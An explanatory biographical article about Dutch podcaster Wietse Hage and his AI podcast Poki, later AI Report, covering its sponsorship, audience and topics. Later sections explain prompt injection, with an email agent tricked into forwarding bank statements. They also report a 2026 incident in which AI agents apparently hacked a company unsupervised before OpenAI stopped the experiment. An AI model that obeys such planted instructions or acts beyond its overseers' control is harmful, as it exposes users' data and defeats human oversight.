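# Wietse Hage: Dutch podcaster and co-host of Poki, later AI Report

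## Hage's career before Poki

Wietse Hage is a Dutch media maker who presents a weekly podcast on artificial intelligence with the entrepreneur Alexander Klöpping. They started it as Poki, short for "Podcast over Kunstmatige Intelligentie" (podcast about artificial intelligence), and renamed it AI Report in early 2025. The first episodes date from June 2023, according to the podcast directory Pod Engine. Hage is known mainly for this show, where he does much of the explaining. It has ranked first on Apple Podcasts' Dutch *Technologie* page, above *Hard Fork* from The New York Times and the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, though the page has no listener numbers. The digital agency DEPT calls it one of the most popular Dutch AI podcasts, but in publicity for a weekly one-minute segment that carries both DEPT's name and the show's.

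Much of the show is about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train a language model on large amounts of text. The model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right fragment more likely next time. After further training on how to respond to requests, the model can write a reply, one fragment after another. An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps. The model chooses an action, software such as a browser or a mailbox performs it, and the result goes back to the model. This repeats until the agent finishes or fails. Codex, the OpenAI programming agent that Hage and Klöpping named in an episode title in May 2026, works this way on computer code. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across the full range of mental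 work. Researchers have no agreed test for it, so people who predict different dates for its arrival may mean different things by the term.

Public information about Hage before June 2023 is scarce. The directories and publicity that name him credit him as a maker of the podcast and its newsletter, but don't mention his education, any earlier employer or how he and Klöpping came to work together. There is no confirmation that he hosted *De Technoloog*, a weekly technology interview programme on the Dutch business radio station BNR Nieuwsradio, or worked on any other BNR programme. BNR credits Herbert Blankesteijn and Ben van der Burg with creating *De Technoloog* and names Mark Beekhuis, previously the stand-in, as Blankesteijn's successor from 1 September 2024. Hage's name is on a Pod Engine page of BNR episodes, but only in what appears to be a list of other podcasts' makers.

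Klöpping's career is much easier to follow than Hage's. Born in Oss in 1987, he studied new media at the University of Amsterdam and became well known for talking about technology on the television talk show *De Wereld Draait Door*. In 2013 he founded Blendle with Marten Blankesteijn. Blendle brought articles from competing newspapers and magazines together on one site and sold them individually for a small sum, so readers didn't need a subscription. The service opened in April 2014 and had 550,000 users by December 2015. Cafeyn now owns it. According to a podcast from VLAIO, the Flemish government's agency for innovation and enterprise, Klöpping has since written the foreword to the Dutch edition of *Co-Intelligence*, a book on working with AI by the American professor Ethan Mollick.

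Klöpping was also an experienced podcaster by the time he started Poki. He has made *POM*, "Een podcast over media" (a podcast about media), with Ernst-Jan Pfauth since 2016. According to the episode notes on TuneIn, in the summer of 2023 they interviewed people from the early Dutch internet, including Marleen Stikker, the "mayor" of the online community De Digitale Stad, and Erik Huizer, who helped connect Dutch universities to the network. They also moved into publishing, and their first title was a Dutch edition of the American journalist Kashmir Hill's book on facial recognition.

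On 3 June 2023, eleven days before Poki's feed began, Klöpping and Pfauth released a POM clip on why there were still so few AI tools. TuneIn's notes for that summer don't mention Hage, so they give no sign that he came to Poki through POM. The newsletter directory Reletter does credit the AI Report newsletter to Hage and Pfauth, together with Klöpping and Xiang Yu Yeung.

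## How Poki is made and paid for

The podcast's feed began on 14 June 2023. By June 2026 Pod Engine counted 132 episodes, the latest from 28 May 2026. That is about one every eight days, so the show has been close to weekly, with occasional gaps such as the two weeks between the episodes of 7 May and 21 May 2026. In spring 2025 new episodes came out on Thursdays, according to dates on the podcast site Podric.

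### Format and staff

Hage and Klöpping usually discuss the week's AI news first and then a main subject, sometimes with a guest. Judging by its title, the 1 May 2025 episode covered news about open-source models from China, an AI that can recognise a beach, and the arrival of Dutch in NotebookLM, Google's tool for working with one's own documents. Guests have included Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, and Pim de Witte, the founder of the AI company General Intuition. Pod Engine also lists Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as a guest.

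The episodes have become longer, from about an hour in 2024 to sometimes more than two hours in spring 2025. The directory My Podcast Data gives an average of 67 minutes for the first 65 episodes, when the show was still called Poki, and Pod Engine gives 80 minutes for all 132. If both directories measured the same feed, the later episodes averaged about an hour and a half. In a two-star review on the directory Rephonic, one listener promised to come back if the show returned to 40 minutes.

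The directories credit only Hage and Klöpping as makers of the podcast. The newsletter has a larger staff. Its editor is the filmmaker Xiang Yu Yeung, according to Reletter. Ernst-Jan Pfauth, Klöpping's partner on POM, also co-founded the journalism site De Correspondent. There is no public breakdown of what he, Hage and the others write for the newsletter.

The makers have also changed how they describe the show. When it was called Poki, they promised to philosophise and try to look into the future while keeping a sharp eye on the present. As AI Report, the show is meant to make AI understandable and translate breakthroughs into practical applications. These descriptions are publicity, and the episodes themselves may have changed less, but the newer one suits a business that also sells a newsletter about using AI in daily life and work.

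### From separate advertisers to a main sponsor

In 2024 the podcast carried advertisements from companies including Squarespace, which sells website-building tools, and Incogni, which asks data brokers to delete its customers' personal details. The makers publicly called for a main sponsor in episodes 13 and 14 of the third season. The move to Substack followed in episode 20. Substack lets makers send a newsletter and a podcast to the same subscribers and charge for part of what they publish. Poki's earlier host was ART19, a company that stores podcasts and distributes them to the apps.

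The newsletter was on Substack by about November 2024. Its issues on Reletter included one on ChatGPT's new web search and one on what Donald Trump's election victory meant for AI. Reletter counted 49 issues at that point and marked the four most recent as paid. The newsletter therefore had paying readers before the podcast had its main sponsor. It also seems to have used the name AI Report before the podcast did, since Reletter's listing under that name dates from only about a month after those issues.

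The main sponsor was DEPT, a digital agency. The sponsorship probably began on 6 February 2025, the date of DEPT's first one-minute segment for the show, which was about AI agents. The podcast changed its name to AI Report around the same time, and by 20 March the new name was in the episode titles on Podric. DEPT's page still added "aka Poki", presumably for listeners who knew the show by its old name.

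DEPT lists 17 segments, the last from 10 July 2025. One appeared every Thursday until 24 April, and five more appeared over the next eleven weeks. Two DEPT employees presented them: Lucas Nutbey, a vice president for experience and engineering, and Marjan Straathof, the head of marketing. Five of the six episode dates on Podric match dates on DEPT's list, which fits DEPT's description of the segments as interludes within the podcast.

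The segments were advertisements presented as advice. In the last one, DEPT described how an unnamed global client used AI to check marketing campaigns for risky language before the legal department saw them. DEPT credits the system with "boosting 'first-time-right' rates by 90%", meaning that far more material passed at the first attempt. But DEPT gives no starting figure, so the rate could have risen from 10% to 19%, for example, or from 50% to 95%. DEPT's page ends with an invitation to get in touch about a project.

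It is unclear whether DEPT still sponsors the show. Pod Engine's June 2026 listing labels the show as having sponsors but doesn't name them. The Apple Podcasts notes for the 20 February 2026 episode don't mention a sponsor, although the audio could still contain an advertisement.

### Subscriptions, lectures and masterclasses

Those notes do advertise the makers' own work. Paying subscribers received a recording of a recent masterclass in their mailbox. The notes for an episode earlier that month had invited listeners to attend it and linked to the subscription page. Subscribers could also get bonus episodes, while the regular podcast remained free. The makers have also offered webinars.

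Organisations can book Hage for a lecture by writing to a separate address to request a talk on AI from "Wietse of Alexander" (Wietse or Alexander). The February notes don't identify who taught the masterclass, and Hage's place on the show isn't enough reason to credit it to him. It is fairly clear in what order lectures, subscriptions and sponsorship became sources of income, but the makers haven't published what they earn from each, so their relative size is unknown.

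### Audience

The best figure for the size of the audience comes from the makers, who celebrated 50,000 newsletter subscribers in an early 2026 episode whose notes are on Rephonic. The figure doesn't separate paying readers from those who get the free issues. It also doesn't count podcast listeners, who presumably overlap only partly with the newsletter's readers.

The podcast ranked first in Apple's Dutch technology chart in February and early March 2026. In February, Rephonic also ranked it 42nd among all podcasts in the Netherlands and tenth in the Belgian technology chart. The overall Dutch ranking is the most informative, because a show can lead a specialist category without being among the country's biggest podcasts. Rephonic counted 119 episodes at the time, and Pod Engine counted 132 in June.

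Hage appeared in the 20 February 2026 episode, and Pod Engine still listed him as one of the two makers in June. Its summaries of the May episodes mention only Klöpping, but they are just a sentence or two long, so they are poor evidence that Hage was absent. No announcement of his departure has been found.

### Independence

The DEPT sponsorship raises a question about independence because the show covers companies that have paid DEPT for its services, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. All three were regular subjects in the months after the deal. Among the six episode titles on Podric from 20 March to 1 May 2025, Google appears in four, OpenAI in two, and WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta, in one.

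Two of the Google titles are flattering. One refers to the company's "surprising comeback" and the other to its place on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no rival offered a better model for the same price. A third mentions controversial uses of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models of the time, on 25 March, which is an ordinary explanation for the praise. Finding out whether the sponsorship softened the coverage would require comparing how the hosts treated DEPT's clients before and after February 2025, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

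DEPT's chief executive was a guest on the episode that announced the sponsorship, so the company got a place in the conversation as well as its advertising. Dimi Albers was chief executive a month earlier, when he discussed DEPT's work with AI in *Simplifying Creative Workflows for Modern Teams with DEPT®* (2025), an episode of another podcast listed on the app Metacast. Hage and Klöpping's listeners learned of the deal in the same episode and could allow for it. But interviewing a sponsor's chief executive is awkward for hosts who may need to ask whether the sponsor's product works.

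Losing a main sponsor would also hurt more than losing one advertiser among several. Subscriptions and lectures make the hosts less dependent on any one company, but they also give them a financial interest in excitement about AI. In the notes for the episode about the 50,000 subscribers, the makers called their subscriber graph a perfect thermometer for the hype around AI. If sign-ups rise with the hype, the makers gain from it. Organisations are also more likely to book a lecture on a subject that seems urgent. This doesn't mean that Hage or Klöpping exaggerates, and subscribers who pay for useful information may leave if it turns out to be wrong.

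A smaller example predates the DEPT deal. In the notes for episodes 6 and 7 of the third season, the makers urged listeners to order the Dutch edition of Ethan Mollick's *Co-Intelligence*, for which Klöpping wrote the foreword. Hage had no known part in the book. Thomas Vervaet called it nuanced and realistic on VLAIO's podcast, though he also called Klöpping one of his great heroes. The makers' recommendation may well have been sincere, but Klöpping had a personal connection to the book.

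No published criticism of the DEPT deal has come to light. The main public criticism of either host is a letter from AI specialists about Klöpping's television work, *AI-specialisten* (2026), published in the Dutch magazine Vrij Nederland. Its signatories include Felienne Hermans, Antal van den Bosch and Iris van Rooij. Hermans, a professor of computer science education at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, jokes with her colleagues about "Klöpping duty", the work of correcting the impression left by each of his appearances.

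The letter was prompted by Klöpping's appearance on the talk show *Eva* on 10 September 2026, where he discussed a hack from that summer. AVROTROS's *Alexander Klöpping over de gevaarlijkste hack in onze geschiedenis* (2026) presented it as the first time an AI had hacked a company entirely on its own. Klöpping also told viewers that some scientists put a specific number on the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. The letter suggests he meant an estimate of about 10% from an Anthropic employee, and argues that nobody has given a basis for that number. It also objects to his describing AI systems as if they were people, for example as panicking at the thought of discovery.

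The letter accepts that the hack was serious but disputes that it shows an AI trying to escape. It argues that an agent depends on ordinary infrastructure, such as network connections, which people can control, and that poor monitoring may have been the cause. It also notes that OpenAI stopped the experiment once it discovered what was happening. These points are a fair reply to talk of extinction, but they are less reassuring about control, because the agents had already acted by the time anyone noticed.

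The letter in Vrij Nederland discusses Klöpping's incentives, which bear on the question of independence. Scientists who appear in the media too often risk their standing among colleagues, and some supporters of the letter would back it only anonymously. Klöpping, according to the letter, has nothing to lose, and more television is good for his brand. Until recently, it adds, he always had a cheerful story about a new app. This concern differs from sponsor pressure, because an agency that sells AI projects has little to gain from a warning about human extinction, while a presenter can attract attention with alarm as easily as with enthusiasm. The argument could extend to the podcast, since a better-known Klöpping presumably brings it listeners, but the letter criticises his television appearances, and that criticism can't simply be applied to Hage. Neither man appears to have replied in public.

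## How Hage explains AI and what he says about its risks

In a five-star review on Rephonic, one listener enjoyed hearing Klöpping as the uninformed interviewer and Hage as the expert, and took this as a sign of the show's level. The joke is that Klöpping is known for explaining technology on television.

The description fits some episodes better than others. In episode 12 of the third season, Hage clearly took the expert's part, showing how he builds apps with several AI tools. But in May 2026 Klöpping built a website with Claude, according to a short, apparently machine-written summary on Pod Engine. Two weeks earlier he had come back from Shenzhen concluding that the city now attracts research and development in all areas of hardware, as well as manufacturing. Klöpping therefore contributes his own demonstrations and reporting, and he probably plays up his ignorance a little to give Hage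 a reason to define terms for listeners.

Hage's own views are much harder to establish. Pod Engine counts 107 transcripts but doesn't display them on its public page. The show notes are written on behalf of both hosts, and episode titles often repeat a claim by a guest or a company. No statement that is clearly his has been found on work, energy use, the arrival of AGI or the danger of advanced models. The episodes do show which questions he and Klöpping chose to discuss.

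### Connecting a model to other software

The show takes on technical material such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the subject of episode 13 of the third season. Anthropic published this standard in November 2024 for connecting language models to other software. Without a shared standard, developers have to write a separate connection for every pairing of an AI assistant with a program, so five assistants and twenty programs would need 100 connections. With MCP, developers add support for the standard once to each assistant and each program, which would mean 25 implementations.

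Suppose someone asks an assistant to find a free hour on Thursday and book a meeting. The calendar's developer has written a small program called an MCP server, which offers functions such as "list appointments" and "create appointment". When the assistant's app connects to the server, it fetches a list of these functions, with each one's name, a plain-language description and the information it needs, such as a date and time. The app then gives that list to the language model along with the user's request.

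The model can't open the calendar itself, so it produces structured text that names a function and gives the details, in this case "list appointments" and Thursday's date. The app passes this to the server, the server looks up the appointments, and the app adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model can now pick a free hour and request the second function. A careful app asks the user for permission before it lets the server change anything.

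MCP's documentation compares the protocol to a USB-C port, because one kind of plug fits many devices. The comparison explains why a standard saves work, but it leaves out that a language model, unlike a cable, has to interpret what it receives. The model chooses a function by reading its description and can choose badly. It may also treat text returned by a program as an instruction.

### What AI is good for

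The show's titles present an optimistic view of programming. According to the Podric listing for the 20 March 2025 episode, a good idea is now enough for people who can't program. That was truer of a prototype than of a finished product. With the tools of that time, a person with no programming experience could make a working app, but would have had trouble noticing that it stored passwords unsafely or lost data when two people used it at once.

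The examples had become more ambitious by February 2026, when Hage and Klöpping discussed Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had released within 26 minutes of each other. The show notes compared the rivalry to Coke and Pepsi. They also mention something Claude had built in two weeks, probably the C compiler that a team of Claude agents wrote in an Anthropic experiment. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run, and is far harder to write than a simple app.

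### Agents with access to a computer

Hage and Klöpping had opposite reactions to an AI agent in early 2026, according to the show notes. The notes call it "MoldBot", presumably meaning Moltbot, an open-source agent previously called Clawdbot. They describe an AI that runs day and night on the user's computer, answers email and orders groceries by itself, and they call this promise both fascinating and frightening. Rephonic's summary doesn't make clear which host was enthusiastic.

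Either reaction was reasonable. Platformer's *Falling in and out of love with Moltbot* recounts how Federico Viticci, a writer at the technology site MacStories, connected the agent to the most important services in his life. He instructed it through voice notes and the messaging app Telegram, and it replaced automations he had been paying another company for. Viticci wondered what would happen to apps if people could ask an AI to do or make whatever they needed.

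The same access creates the danger. An agent that answers email has to read messages from strangers, and one of those messages might contain an instruction to forward the user's bank statements. The language model receives both the user's instructions and the stranger's message as text, and it has no fully reliable way to keep them apart. If it follows the stranger's instruction, it can use every permission the user has given it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A chatbot without access to anything could at worst write a bad reply, but an agent with a mailbox and a payment method could do real damage before its owner noticed.

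The show discussed Claude's ability to operate a user's computer in its episode of 26 March 2026. Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* suggests having Claude check email every morning or collect figures every week. Users can assign it a task from their phone and find the finished work on their computer later. Anthropic also warns that Claude can make mistakes and that threats keep changing. It advises users to start with apps they trust and keep sensitive data out of them, and it blocks some apps by default. The advice is sensible but hard to follow when Claude is checking email, because most people's mailboxes are full of sensitive data.

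Soon after the Moltbot episode, Hage and Klöpping discussed Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. According to the show notes, one and a half million bots had posted there within a week while their "humans" slept, and the most popular post was a philosophical reflection involving Claude and divinity. One person can register many bots, so the number is less impressive than it sounds. A bot's post about divinity is also weak evidence of what it would do unprompted, because its owner may have told it what to write about.

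### Work and energy use

The title of the 27 March 2025 episode listed the future of work first. Two weeks later the show covered a company that had made AI use compulsory for its staff. This was probably Shopify, whose chief executive had just told employees to show why AI couldn't do a job before asking for more people. In May 2026 Hage and Klöpping asked whether everyone in the Netherlands should get AI for free. Free access would help people who can't afford a subscription, but it wouldn't protect anyone whose employer decides to hire fewer people.

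The makers invited a specialist to discuss energy use in episode 9 of the third season: Duuk Baten of SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and other educational and research institutions. Estimates of AI's energy use depend heavily on what they include. Training a model takes a great deal of electricity once, which can be spread over every later use. Each request also takes electricity, and more when the model reads or writes more text. An agent may call the model dozens of times for one task, so a figure for a single chatbot reply can't simply be applied to agents, the tools the show now discusses most.

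### AGI and dangerous models

The title of the 7 May 2026 episode attributed to Anthropic a forecast that "the last invention" would come in 2028. The phrase goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, so it would be the last invention people needed to make. Hage's own date for AGI, if he has given one, is not in the show's titles or notes.

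Hage has recommended *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei avoids the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI", meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, but might take much longer. In the essay's best-known argument, he expects such systems to achieve in five to ten years the progress in biology that would otherwise take fifty to a hundred. The recommendation suggests that Hage takes the optimistic case seriously, though he may only partly agree with the essay.

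Amodei's later companion piece on the risks, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), starts from the same definition, because he thinks a discussion of danger should be precise about how capable the AI is. He favours limited rules for now, while researchers find out whether the evidence supports stronger ones.

An episode of 10 April 2026 covered an Anthropic model that the company considered too dangerous to release. The model was probably Mythos, which Anthropic said could find large numbers of weaknesses in operating systems, browsers and servers. Aline Klingenberg, a law professor at the University of Groningen, compared the situation to a world where nobody can lock anything any more. Her colleague Evgeni Moyakine pointed to the risk of misuse. Software makers can use such a model to find and fix weaknesses, but attackers can use it to find the same weaknesses and break in, and many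 users install fixes late.

In *Fail Safe* (2026), an article for the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, Adam Maguire discussed what would follow if Anthropic's claim was true, without assuming that it was. A company benefits when people believe its product is almost too powerful to sell. But outsiders can check a claim about software weaknesses more easily than a forecast about AGI, because the makers of the affected software can test whether each weakness exists. Klöpping's later remarks on television about human extinction were his own, and it would be wrong to use them to fill the gap in Hage's views.

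In December 2024, Hage made predictions for 2025. Comparing them with what happened that year would be a useful test of his judgment, but no written account of them has been found.

### What listeners think

Listeners on Rephonic gave the show an average of 4.5 out of 5 across 468 ratings. Their most common complaint is its length. One found the show a little long-winded but listened every week anyway. Another thought it unsuitable for a quick update but valued that, because there was already enough superficial coverage. The listener who called Hage the expert suggested training an AI to make a 40-minute summary of each episode.

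One reviewer made a more specific criticism, that the hosts understand the digital world better than the physical one, and corrected a word from each. Klöpping had said "sicilium" for *silicium*, the Dutch word for silicon, and Hage had said "elektromicroscoop" for *elektronenmicroscoop*, an electron microscope. These slips of vocabulary don't show that either man misunderstood how chips or microscopes work. The reviewer still gave five stars and praised the metaphors as very illuminating. No reply from Hage or Klöpping to these reviews has been found.

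The praise is better evidence that the explanations are clear than that they are correct, because the same reviewer relies on the podcast to keep up with AI. A listener who does that can catch a mispronounced word more easily than a misleading metaphor.
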